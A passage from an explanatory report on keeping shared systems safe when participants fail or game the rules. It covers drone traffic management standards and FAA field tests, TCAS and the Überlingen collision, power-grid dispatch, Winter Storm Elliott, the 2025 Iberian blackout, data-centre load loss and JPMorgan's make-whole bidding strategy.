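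Honest reporting removes only some of the waste. Liu and Hansen studied 1,210 programs at 33 US airports in 2019. They estimated that the delayed flights would have landed an average of 35.4 minutes earlier if the FAA had not held them on the ground, given the number of aircraft each airport could actually land. This is partly because the FAA has to choose a landing rate hours in advance, using an uncertain weather forecast. Flights are also supposed to leave within five minutes of their assigned departure times, but problems at the gate or on the taxiway can make them miss their slots even when the airline has reported everything it knows.

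## How are aircraft kept apart when a flight plan fails?

An aircraft that misses its landing slot delays other flights, but one that strays from its planned route or height can hit another aircraft. Aviation therefore uses three layers of protection against collisions.

Flights are planned so that no two should be in the same place at the same time. If a plan fails, the next layer is tactical separation. Usually a controller watching a radar screen tells a pilot to turn, climb or descend before two aircraft come too close. The last resort is collision avoidance, in which the pilot gets instructions from onboard equipment less than a minute before a possible collision.

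Airliners have all three layers. Most small drones fly too low for controllers to direct them, so they depend much more on planning.

### Filing a flight with no central coordinator

An intersection has one manager, but drone operators can choose among competing companies called service suppliers, and no supplier holds every plan. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21, 2021) lets these suppliers work together.

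A flight's reservation consists of one or more volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a start and end time. A delivery might need a chain of overlapping volumes along its route, while a survey might need a single volume over a field. The operator's supplier makes the volumes large enough to allow for wind, navigation errors and a late departure, so that the drone stays inside them for a set share of the flight, typically 95%. Two plans conflict if a volume from one overlaps a volume from the other in both space and time. Other suppliers can check for this without knowing how the drone flies, whereas an intersection manager has to work out each car's path itself.

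Suppliers find one another's plans through a shared discovery service. It stores each plan's approximate location and which supplier has the details. Each plan has a version number, which changes whenever the plan does. Before filing, a supplier asks the service which plans are nearby, fetches their details from the other suppliers and looks for conflicts. It then files its own plan along with the version numbers of the nearby plans. If any of those version numbers is missing or out of date, the service rejects the filing.

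Suppose operators A and B, who use different suppliers, both want the airspace over a park from 10:30 to 10:40. Their suppliers check it at the same moment, learn that it is free, and file without version numbers. The discovery service processes A's filing first and accepts it. B's filing now lacks the version number of A's plan, so the service rejects it and identifies the plan that B's supplier missed. B's supplier fetches that plan, sees the overlap and moves B's flight to 10:45. It files again with A's version number, and the service accepts the filing.

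InterUSS, a Linux Foundation project that publishes test software for suppliers, has an automated test for this kind of refusal. The test files one plan, then tries to file an overlapping plan without the first plan's version number. The discovery service must refuse the second plan and list the first in its reply.

The version number shows that a supplier has the neighbouring plan, but not that the supplier's own flight avoids it. The discovery service stores only approximate locations, so it can't check for an exact overlap. A supplier with faulty software, or one that favoured its own customers, could hold A's version number and still file a flight through A's airspace. The safety invariant therefore depends on every supplier comparing the plans correctly.

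Regulators decide which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If overlap is not allowed, the flight planned first keeps its place. ASTM sets no rules for fair access, although suppliers must log data that could inform such rules later. Without such rules, operators have a reason to book early and request more than they need, much like the cars that could cancel a reservation without penalty.

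A higher-priority flight can displace one already planned. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft product document from the drone company DroneUp, describes shared US rules that DroneUp had to adopt by 6 March 2026. The rules set two priority levels, and an operator that wants the higher one must justify it to a committee. The simulated intersection had no such check on cars that claimed to be ambulances.

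### When a drone leaves its volume

Suppose a gust blows drone A out of its volume. Its supplier compares the drone's reported position with the plan and declares the flight nonconforming. It would do the same if the position reports stopped for longer than a set time, a fail-safe default. The supplier then adds a volume covering the area where the drone may be, even if it overlaps those of other flights, and alerts the suppliers of nearby flights.

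One of those flights is drone B, whose route crosses the new volume. B's supplier can now request A's live position, which it could not do while A was following its plan. The standard does not cover tactical separation and leaves B's operator to decide whether to change course, land or carry on.

If A returns to its original volume, its supplier removes the extra volume and the flight becomes active again. If A stays outside too long, or its operator loses control of it, the flight becomes "contingent" and can only end. The supplier then replaces the original plan with volumes that cover everywhere A might go, which in the worst case is everywhere within its remaining range.

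This kind of conformance monitoring is better at catching faults than deliberately false data, because the position data come from the drone or its operator. An operator who falsified them could appear to be following the plan. Suppliers also review each operator's flights over time and notify any operator whose drones leave their volumes too often. ASTM suggests the cause might be badly drawn volumes or a problem with the operator's procedures.

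### The FAA field test

The FAA tested the standard with NASA and six suppliers. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) covers real and simulated flights at one site in New York and another split between Virginia and Texas. Some drones were deliberately sent out of their volumes to test the monitoring, and others left unexpectedly.

| | New York | Virginia and Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Flights analysed | 105 | 255 |
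| Left the plan on purpose | 36 | 16 |
| Left the plan unexpectedly | 5 (5%) | 34 (13%) |
| Time within which 95% of alerts reached other suppliers | 4.5 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Slowest alert | 272 seconds | 84 seconds |

The standard requires 95% of these alerts to arrive within 5 seconds, so only New York met it. The FAA suggested that network delays or data collection errors might explain the slowest alerts. In Virginia and Texas, the unexpected departures usually happened because a drone strayed, a flight ran past its end time or a supplier's software failed.

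The FAA saw the 5% figure in New York as a possible sign that the volumes were the right size, since drones are meant to stay inside them 95% of the time. But the 5% is a share of flights, while the 95% is a share of flying time. A flight that strayed for two seconds would count toward the 5% but barely reduce the share of time spent inside the volumes.

Planning went more smoothly. Operators could see the other plans on their screens, and the suppliers accepted most flights on the first attempt. Changing a plan during a flight was harder because some suppliers' software could not do it, so the operator had to land the drone first.

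### Tests that suppliers must pass

Before the field test, each supplier ran the InterUSS tests on its own software, but the tests covered only part of the standard. The FAA concluded that the tests should cover all the appropriate requirements, and that testing several suppliers together might also help.

The field test also checked suppliers' digital signatures. Suppliers signed 99% of the messages that required a signature, and fewer than 0.1% of the signatures failed the check. The original plan included a participant that would send bad data on purpose, but the organisers dropped that part of the test. So the results show that cooperative suppliers can sign their messages, but not that they would reject forged messages.

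Wing, a drone delivery company that took part in the test, provided the server that authorized suppliers to exchange data. This caused no problems, but the FAA recommended considering a neutral host in future, because a company that manages flights could have a conflict of interest.

The FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024) sets out the criteria for approving suppliers in the near term. A supplier that checks plans for conflicts must submit a report from an accepted set of automated tests. It must also keep its data for at least 45 days and give it to the FAA within three business days of a request. For some other criteria, a written declaration from the supplier can be enough.

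The matrix also covers suppliers that go offline. Other suppliers should give the offline supplier's unstarted flights the lowest priority, so that they can plan over those flights. However, according to the matrix, this test does not apply for now because nobody will mark a supplier as down. Presumably an unreachable supplier's plans would keep blocking the airspace, which is safe but wasteful.

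The FAA also marks a more important test, which covers the nonconforming and contingent states, as not applicable. Its stated reason is "no CMSA". CMSA is the standard's abbreviation for live conformance monitoring that alerts other suppliers. The scheme can therefore approve suppliers that keep planned flights apart but don't warn one another when a drone strays.

### When planning alone is not enough

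How often can drones stray before this becomes too dangerous? Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, a NASA study, assume that planning prevents every collision as long as all flights keep to their plans. They estimate the chance of this as

S = (1 − p/2)^(m(m − 1))

where p is the chance that a flight leaves its plan and m is the number of flights per hour. They use p/2 because a drone that strays does so halfway through its flight on average, which makes about half of its volumes wrong. With m flights there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and both flights in each pair must keep to their plans. The overall risk of a collision is then

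R = B(1 − S)

where B is the risk with no planning at all. Xue and colleagues set a target of one collision per 10 million flight hours and tried three values of B, from one in a million for sparse traffic to one in a hundred for dense traffic. The table shows the largest share of flights that could leave their plans in each case, according to the formula.

| Flights per hour | Sparse traffic (B = 10⁻⁶) | Medium traffic (B = 10⁻⁴) | Dense traffic (B = 10⁻²) |
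|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 4.5 million |
| 50 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 120 million |

In the field test, 1 in 20 flights in New York unexpectedly deviated from their flight plans, as did about 1 in 8 in Virginia and Texas. The New York rate would be acceptable only in the easiest case in the table, and the Virginia and Texas rate would not be acceptable in any of the cases.

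The formula is probably too strict, because it treats the pairs as independent. A single stray drone affects every pair it belongs to, so the formula counts the same failure many times. Counting each flight only once raises the limit for 50 flights an hour in medium traffic from 1 in 1.2 million to about 1 in 50,000. That is still 2,500 times lower than the rate in New York, so the case for live monitoring still holds.

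The study overstates the benefit of monitoring, however, because it assumes that other suppliers learn of a stray drone instantly and that their drones always avoid it. Some field-test alerts took 7.3 seconds. In that time, a drone travels 110 metres at 15 metres per second, the speed that Xue and colleagues assume just before a collision.

The answer also depends on which harm is considered. Drones carry no passengers, so Xue and colleagues repeated the analysis for injuries to people on the ground, using medium traffic. With a limit of 15 injuries per million flight hours, planning alone was enough everywhere except over dense crowds, however often drones strayed. But with 10,000 flights an hour for 14 hours a day, that limit would allow 766 injuries a year. When they lowered the limit to the equivalent of 10 injuries a year, the rate of straying mattered even in rural areas.

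### Rules in the United States and Europe

The United States has no final rule yet for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA proposed one, Part 108, in August 2025. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the final version had been under White House review since July 2026 and was due by 7 December. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that a companion rule, Part 146, would require suppliers to get FAA certification.

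Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. This is controversial because the duty would fall on pilots who have no part in the reservation system and may not see a small drone in time. The FAA reopened public comments on the question in January 2026. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

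In the European Union, Regulation 2021/664 has applied since January 2023 to "U-space", the areas that member states designate for managed drone traffic. Operators there need an authorisation from a certified supplier before each flight. Special operations, such as police flights, have priority; otherwise, the earlier request has priority. Conformance monitoring is compulsory only where a member state requires it. Crewed aircraft that enter U-space without air traffic control must make their positions known electronically. The US proposal would instead take away the right of way from some crewed aircraft that do not.

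### How two airliners choose opposite directions

For airliners, the last layer of protection is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without a controller or a shared plan. About once a second, it sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. TCAS calculates the distance to each aircraft from how long the reply takes, then divides it by the closing speed to estimate the time left before the aircraft meet. Two airliners 10 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres per second have 25 seconds.

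TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb" or "Descend", roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

The two aircraft must not choose the same direction. When one TCAS unit selects a climb, it sends the other a message that rules out climbing, so the other selects a descent. If both select the same direction simultaneously, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Every transponder has a unique address, so this rule always breaks the tie without negotiation. The rule is arbitrary, like the discovery service's practice of accepting whichever drone plan arrives first, but it takes almost no time to apply.

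### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying a group of Russian schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was running two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on the controller's screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach Zurich by phone.

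The report that Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, published in 2004 gives the sequence.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
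| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. TCAS had instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, as designed. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend. Either TCAS or the controller alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved in opposite directions. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended.

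The controller did not know that the Boeing had received a TCAS advisory to descend. Its crew reported the advisory by radio, but the controller was busy with another aircraft and did not hear. The BFU blamed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS advisory. It also found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual, for example, described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid.

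In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, clarified that a pilot must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise. A controller who learns of an advisory must stop giving that aircraft conflicting instructions. TCAS must take priority because each aircraft's advisory depends on the other's, which the controller may not know. A later version of the software, 7.1, also checks whether an aircraft is following its advisory and, if not, can reverse the instructions to both aircraft.

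### What the proof about ACAS X covers

Engineers wrote the decision rules of TCAS by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, a computer works out the advice before flight. The designers assign penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and changes of direction, and model how pilots and aircraft are likely to behave. The computer then finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty for each situation and stores it in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the advice for the current situation. The FAA's 2024 criteria for drone services include a standard for a version of ACAS X designed for small drones.

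The table is far too large to check by reading. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead used a computer-checked proof in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2017). They defined a danger zone extending 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically around an aircraft. For each kind of advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which following it would keep the other aircraft out of that zone, and proved the result correct.

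In the basic model, the two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed, and the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. The pilot responds within a set time and at least as strongly as the model requires, and the sensors make no errors. The Überlingen collision would have broken two of these assumptions, because the Tupolev changed its vertical speed and its crew did not follow the advisory.

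Jeannin and colleagues then compared the proven conditions with the actual table and found situations where ACAS X gave advice that the proof did not support. Their proof therefore shows when advice is safe, but not that ACAS X always gives safe advice. The comparison showed the developers which entries to examine while they were still working on the system.

### Missing and false signals

The proof also assumes the reported positions are correct. TCAS and much of air traffic control's radar rely on the same transponders, so one failure can weaken both layers at once. In 2006, a business jet whose transponder was not transmitting collided with an airliner over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the airliner. Neither aircraft's TCAS had given a warning, and controllers had no reliable reading of the jet's altitude.

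A false signal can make TCAS react to an aircraft that does not exist. Transponder replies carry no digital signature, so TCAS cannot verify cryptographically that a reply is genuine. In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that false signals could put fake aircraft on a crew's display and might trigger resolution advisories. It considered an attack unlikely outside a laboratory but said no fix was available. The rule adopted after Überlingen makes such an attack more serious, because pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even when a controller disagrees.

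## What does a grid operator do when a power plant does not deliver?

A power plant that stops producing affects everyone on the same grid at once, because grids store very little electricity, whereas an aircraft that strays from its plan endangers only those near it. The grid operator therefore writes a schedule that should survive the loss of any one major component, and keeps several physical defences ready. Markets add payments and penalties to give plant owners a reason to deliver what they sold.

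### Dispatch as a calculation

Dispatch means deciding how much each plant should produce. In simplified form, the operator chooses the outputs that minimise the total cost

Σ cᵢgᵢ

subject to three conditions:

Σ gᵢ = D

0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ Gᵢ for every plant i

|fₗ(k)| ≤ Fₗ for every line l and every failure k

Here gᵢ is the output of plant i in megawatts (MW), cᵢ is its asking price per megawatt-hour (MWh), Gᵢ is its maximum output, and D is total demand. Fₗ is the most power that line l can carry, and fₗ(k) is the power that would flow on it if component k failed, with k = 0 meaning no failure. The operator can change these flows only by changing the plants' outputs, because physics determines how electricity spreads across the available lines. Engineers call the last condition the N−1 rule, because a grid with N components must still work with any one of them missing.

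Suppose a city needs 300 MW. Plant A is far away and sells power at $20 per MWh, while plant B is in the city and sells it at $50. Each can produce up to 400 MW. Two identical lines connect A to the city, and each can carry 200 MW. If nothing failed, A could supply the whole city for $6,000 an hour, with 150 MW on each line. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry all 300 MW. The operator therefore limits A to 200 MW and takes the other 100 MW from B. The total cost is then 200 × $20 + 100 × $50 = $9,000 an hour, so protecting against a line failure adds $3,000 an hour.

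The guarantee covers only the failures on the list, as with Au and colleagues' evasion plans for intersections. The N−1 rule considers one failure at a time, and the simplified calculation leaves out voltage, which operators check separately. Both gaps matter in the failures described below.

### Paying for a shortfall

Once the day-ahead and real-time markets have both settled, a plant receives

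pq + p′(q′ − q)

where q is the amount it sold the day before at price p, q′ is the amount it delivered, and p′ is the real-time price.

For example, a plant sells 100 MWh at $40 per MWh, for $4,000, but delivers only 70 MWh. It must buy back the missing 30 MWh at the real-time price, which has risen to $200 per MWh because power is short. That costs $6,000, so the plant loses $2,000 before fuel costs.

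This charge isn't a fine, because the plant pays what the replacement power is worth. If the real-time price had been $25 and the plant's fuel cost $30 per MWh, buying back the 30 MWh would have cost $750 and saved $900 of fuel. With enough notice to the operator, that would have been a sensible choice, since a cheaper plant could fill the gap. The plant also pays the same whatever caused the shortfall, so the operator doesn't have to work out the motive. (Other payments, such as the make-whole payments that cover a plant's costs, are easier to exploit.)

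### The physical defences

In the seconds after a plant fails, long before payments are settled, the missing energy comes from the spinning generators at other plants, which slow down as they give it up. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, falls as they slow. Any plant can measure the frequency locally, so it can detect a shortage without receiving a message.

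| Defence | How fast it acts | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic frequency response | Within seconds | Each plant's own frequency reading |
| Reserves | Typically within about 10 minutes | A signal from the operator |
| Operator instructions | Minutes to hours | Decisions by control-room staff |
| Automatic disconnection of customers | Well under a second, once frequency is too low | Relays that measure frequency locally |

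Many plants have a control that raises output in proportion to the fall in frequency. With a common setting, a 5% fall would call for an increase equal to the plant's full capacity. Suppose a 1,000 MW plant fails and the plants that respond have a combined capacity of 50,000 MW. They must add 2% of their capacity, so the frequency settles 2% of 5%, or 0.1%, below the normal 60 Hz, at 59.94 Hz. This automatic response stops the fall but can't bring the frequency back to 60 Hz, and it works only if the plants have room to produce more.

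After the automatic response, the operator calls on reserves. It pays some plants to hold back part of their capacity and some customers to stand ready to use less. Using these reserves restores the frequency and frees the automatic response to deal with the next failure. Operators usually hold at least enough reserves to replace the largest single source of power. If reserves run short, operators can start slower plants, buy power from neighbouring grids, ask the public to save electricity and, as a last resort, order utilities to disconnect customers in rotation.

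Automatic disconnection is the last step in a slow shortage, but in a fast collapse it happens before anyone can give an instruction. It is the closest thing the grid has to a fail-safe default, but it is much harsher than the default at an intersection, where cars that are refused a reservation wait safely. Most electricity customers never request a reservation, so the operator has no request to refuse and can only cut off people who have done nothing wrong. Some of them need the power for heating or medical equipment.

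Financial penalties work in advance, when the prospect of a large charge can persuade a plant's owner to insulate pipes in October or store extra fuel. Once the pipes have frozen, the charge transfers money but doesn't restore the missing power.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott reached the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. About 12,000 MW of capacity in PJM's region was already on forced outage at the start of 23 December, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott FAQ* (2023). At the peak, 24% of PJM's generating capacity was unexpectedly offline, and gas plants made up about 70% of the unplanned outages, according to PJM's official report, as cited by Utility Dive. In that report, PJM called the outages "unprecedented and not anticipated".

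PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) explains that cold and wind broke generators, froze gas supplies and pushed up demand, but that PJM kept its own system reliable while some of its neighbours had power cuts.

PJM pays power plants all year for promising to be available when it needs them, and it charges those that break the promise. After Winter Storm Elliott, it charged about 750 resources a total of about $1.8 billion, or 83% of the nearly $2.2 billion they had earned from these payments for the year. Owners challenged the charges, and PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Info* reports that FERC later approved a settlement of all the complaints, so the amount they finally paid may differ from the original $1.8 billion.

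The penalty rules were in place before the storm, and almost a quarter of the capacity still failed. More plants might have failed without the rules, but we can't tell from the outage figures. Penalties work best on things an owner controls, and the owner of a gas plant can protect the plant's pipes but can't thaw a supplier's frozen well.

Many participants had clearly broken a commitment, although the totals don't separate owners who neglected their plants from those who prepared and were unlucky. The planning was also inadequate, because the N−1 rule treats failures as separate events, whereas one cold front disabled hundreds of plants. This was foreseeable, since FERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) treats the outages as a recurrence of earlier cold-weather failures. Safe defaults seem to have played little part, because the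 plants failed from a shared cause and did not cause one another to fail.

The measurement of who had delivered was also open to question. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) recommended reviewing how PJM calculates the performance of customers and efficiency schemes that are paid to reduce demand, so that PJM could check whether their bonuses reflected the help they had given.

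### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power because the voltage rose too high. The day had begun with no shortage of electricity, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. Demand before the blackout was 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation, and full restoration took up to 16 hours.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish plants were absorbing reactive power that morning. When one of them disconnected, the grid lost the plant's output and the plant also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

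POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence from the 472-page final report by a panel of 49 European experts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW |
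| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Relays began to cut off customers as the frequency fell to 48 Hz, Carbon Brief reports. The relays worked as intended, but they were designed for a shortage of supply. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. They may have raised the voltage further, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, and the panel found that lightly loaded lines had helped push the voltage up.

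Some participants appear to have broken rules. The panel found plants that disconnected at voltages below the required threshold, and others that disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Several large conventional plants did not keep their reactive power close to a set value for the required 75% of the time, and they faced no economic consequence.

Other plants did harm while following the rules. Spain required wind and solar plants to keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. In the last minute before the first big disconnection, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, so they absorbed proportionally less reactive power. The panel linked such fast changes partly to market schedules, which means a plant could help destabilise the grid while keeping to its schedule.

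The rules also left almost no safety margin. Spain allowed the voltage on its 400-kilovolt (kV) network to reach 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the gap between the highest voltage Spain allowed and the level above which a plant could disconnect was either zero or 5 kV.

Disconnecting at high voltage is a sensible default for a single plant because it protects expensive equipment. It became dangerous when many plants disconnected in response to the same voltage rise, because each disconnection raised the voltage further. Rooftop solar panels also disconnected, but the operators could not see this. Shortly before the collapse, the operators had damped two bouts of unstable power flows by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. They could have lowered it with devices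 called shunt reactors, but staff had to connect these by hand, and only about 58% of the capacity was in use at 12:32.

The panel's simulations suggest that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The inertia of more spinning generators would not by itself have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. This is evidence that adding more of a grid's usual reserves is not enough.

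The division of blame between the participants and the rules is still disputed. Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, maintained in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (March 2026) that the necessary rules and tools had existed, and warned that excessively detailed rules can become a pretext for not meeting broader duties. The expert panel put more emphasis on rules that needed to change. Each view fits part of the evidence, but the CNMC has an interest in defending the rules because it writes many of them.

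In April, the CNMC opened penalty proceedings over apparent breaches that had lasted for long periods. CNMC (2026) stressed that these cases do not by themselves attribute the blackout to any company. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), objected that it was having to prove its innocence and accused the CNMC of a conflict of interest. The first proposed penalties came in December 2026, more than 19 months after the collapse, which took about 90 seconds. They are for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000 according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that three cases are classed as "very serious", including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and the utility Iberdrola.

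The plan for restarting the grid also had weaknesses. Attempts to restart several Spanish regions from their own power plants failed, so operators had to re-energise them from neighbouring areas. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports the CNMC's warning that nobody has fully tested the restoration process.

### Data centres that leave together

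A grid can also fail when customers suddenly stop taking power. On 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States. NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, describes what followed in its *Incident Review*.

Most faults on power lines are brief, so the line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it, three times from each end. This fault was permanent, and the attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the protection equipment cleared every one correctly. But many nearby data centres had controls that counted dips and, typically after three in one minute, switched the data centre to its own backup power until staff reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. The total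 loss was about 1,500 MW.

Frequency and voltage rose because there was too much supply. Neither reached a dangerous level that day, though operators had to bring the voltage down. NERC noted that planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants but not for the loss of so much demand. Disconnecting customers, the grid's last defence against a shortage, would make a surplus worse.

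A larger event followed in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that another 230 kV line failed and that the protection equipment again disconnected it properly. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to leave the grid. The feedback was the same kind as in Spain, but with customers disconnecting instead of power plants. PJM and the local utility, Dominion, put the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures. PJM quickly told power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine of the 30 minutes allowed.

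The data centres had broken no NERC reliability standard, because those standards did not apply to them. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a missing rule and of safe defaults combining badly. Switching to backup power is an excellent default for a data centre's owner because, according to a commentary in POWER Magazine, an unnecessary switch costs almost nothing, while a loss of power to the computers can be very expensive. But companies copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites reacted together. The line's repeated attempts to reconnect were also a reasonable default, but they produced the three dips that the data centres were counting.

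A penalty could discourage owners from disconnecting, but the operator would still have to handle the surplus before the penalty could be collected. The more direct remedy is a ride-through rule, which requires equipment to stay connected through brief disturbances. Wind and solar plants had caused similar problems earlier, and PJM and its members responded in 2019 with voluntary guidelines. Voluntary rules are weak here because each owner bears the risk of staying connected, while the whole grid benefits.

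Regulators have begun to impose binding rules. Texas approved ride-through rules for data centres in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for data centres by the end of the year. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM expected NERC's first set to leave out minimum ride-through requirements, which should follow in 2027.

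## How have sellers exploited power market rules and unchecked claims?

Under ordinary settlement, a plant pays for power it fails to deliver. But other payments in power markets depend on what a seller bids or claims, and some sellers have collected large sums this way while giving the grid little or nothing in return.

### Make-whole payments

Once a large gas plant is running, it must produce at least a minimum output, even in hours when the market price is below its costs. If owners had to bear that loss whenever the grid operator turned a plant on, they would have a reason to stay out of the market or raise their bids. Operators therefore guarantee that a plant they turn on will recover its bid. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) gives an example. If California's operator turns on a plant that bid $50 per MWh and the market price is $30, the operator adds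 a make-whole payment of $20 per MWh.

The guarantee covers the plant's bid, which can be higher than its cost. In California, an owner submitted one price for the whole block of energy at minimum output and another for each MWh above it. The price for the minimum block could be up to twice the plant's estimated cost. The extra presumably allowed for errors in the estimate, but it also let owners profit when the operator ran a plant at a loss. Competition normally limits this, because the operator's software doesn't select plants that are too expensive.

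### JPMorgan's Strategy A

In 2010, JPMorgan's energy trading arm controlled two gas plants at Huntington Beach in Southern California. The grid operator rarely used them, and they lost money from January to August. In September, JPMorgan began bidding in a way that FERC calls Strategy A.

For one of the plants, JPMorgan asked $8,199 for the first 91 MWh. That is about $90 per MWh, or twice the estimated cost of $45. Day-ahead prices averaged $30 to $35, so the software would not have chosen this block alone. But JPMorgan bid −$30 per MWh for output above the minimum, the lowest price the rules allowed. In other words, it offered to pay the operator to take that energy. If the software took another 91 MWh at −$30, for example, the average price for the whole output would be

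(8,199 − 91 × 30)/182 ≈ $30 per MWh

This looked competitive, so the software scheduled the plant. JPMorgan was then sure of receiving at least $90 for every MWh of minimum output.

JPMorgan often avoided delivering the cheap energy by bidding slightly above the market price in the real-time market. The software then usually bought that energy from other plants and scheduled JPMorgan's plant to run at its minimum. JPMorgan had to buy back the energy it had sold at the day-ahead price, but it kept the $90 block.

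The buyback also increased the make-whole payment by setting one factor in California's formula to zero. At a market price of $30 per MWh, an ordinary make-whole payment would have added $60 to bring the total to $90. JPMorgan instead received a make-whole payment of the full $90, on top of its market revenue for the same energy.

| | One plant, 22 September 2010 | Both plants, September 2010 to March 2011 |
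|---|---|---|
| Market revenue | $71,962 | $21.9 million |
| Fuel and operating costs | $106,567 | $29.5 million |
| Loss at market prices | $34,605 | $7.6 million |
| Make-whole payments | $159,987 | $34.6 million |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 | $27.0 million |

The two plants needed $7.6 million to break even and received more than four times that amount. In October 2010, JPMorgan staff projected that the same bidding could earn $1.5 billion to $2 billion from the firm's California plants by the end of 2018, after rent and other costs.

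### How the market monitors responded

Grid operators have market monitors that look for abusive bidding and can refer cases to FERC. In March and April 2011, California's monitor asked JPMorgan to explain its bids. The traders replied that they wanted the operator to choose their plants and wanted to respond to real-time prices, but they did not mention make-whole payments.

The monitor also asked why they had bid −$30 instead of agreeing to accept any market price, which would have made the plants even more likely to be scheduled. They answered that accepting any price might bring in too little money. They did not mention that a seller who does so cannot receive make-whole payments. The monitor first requested the firm's profit estimates in late March, but JPMorgan did not hand over its trading desk's spreadsheets until October. The operator later fined it $486,000 for the delay.

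Without waiting for the spreadsheets, California's operator asked FERC on 25 March 2011 to approve a rule change that would block Strategy A, which had begun about six months earlier. In 2011 and 2012, California's operator and MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest, made four emergency requests in response to JPMorgan's bidding. They asked for each new rule to apply from the day they requested it, so that JPMorgan could not keep collecting the payments while FERC considered the change. FERC approved all four requests.

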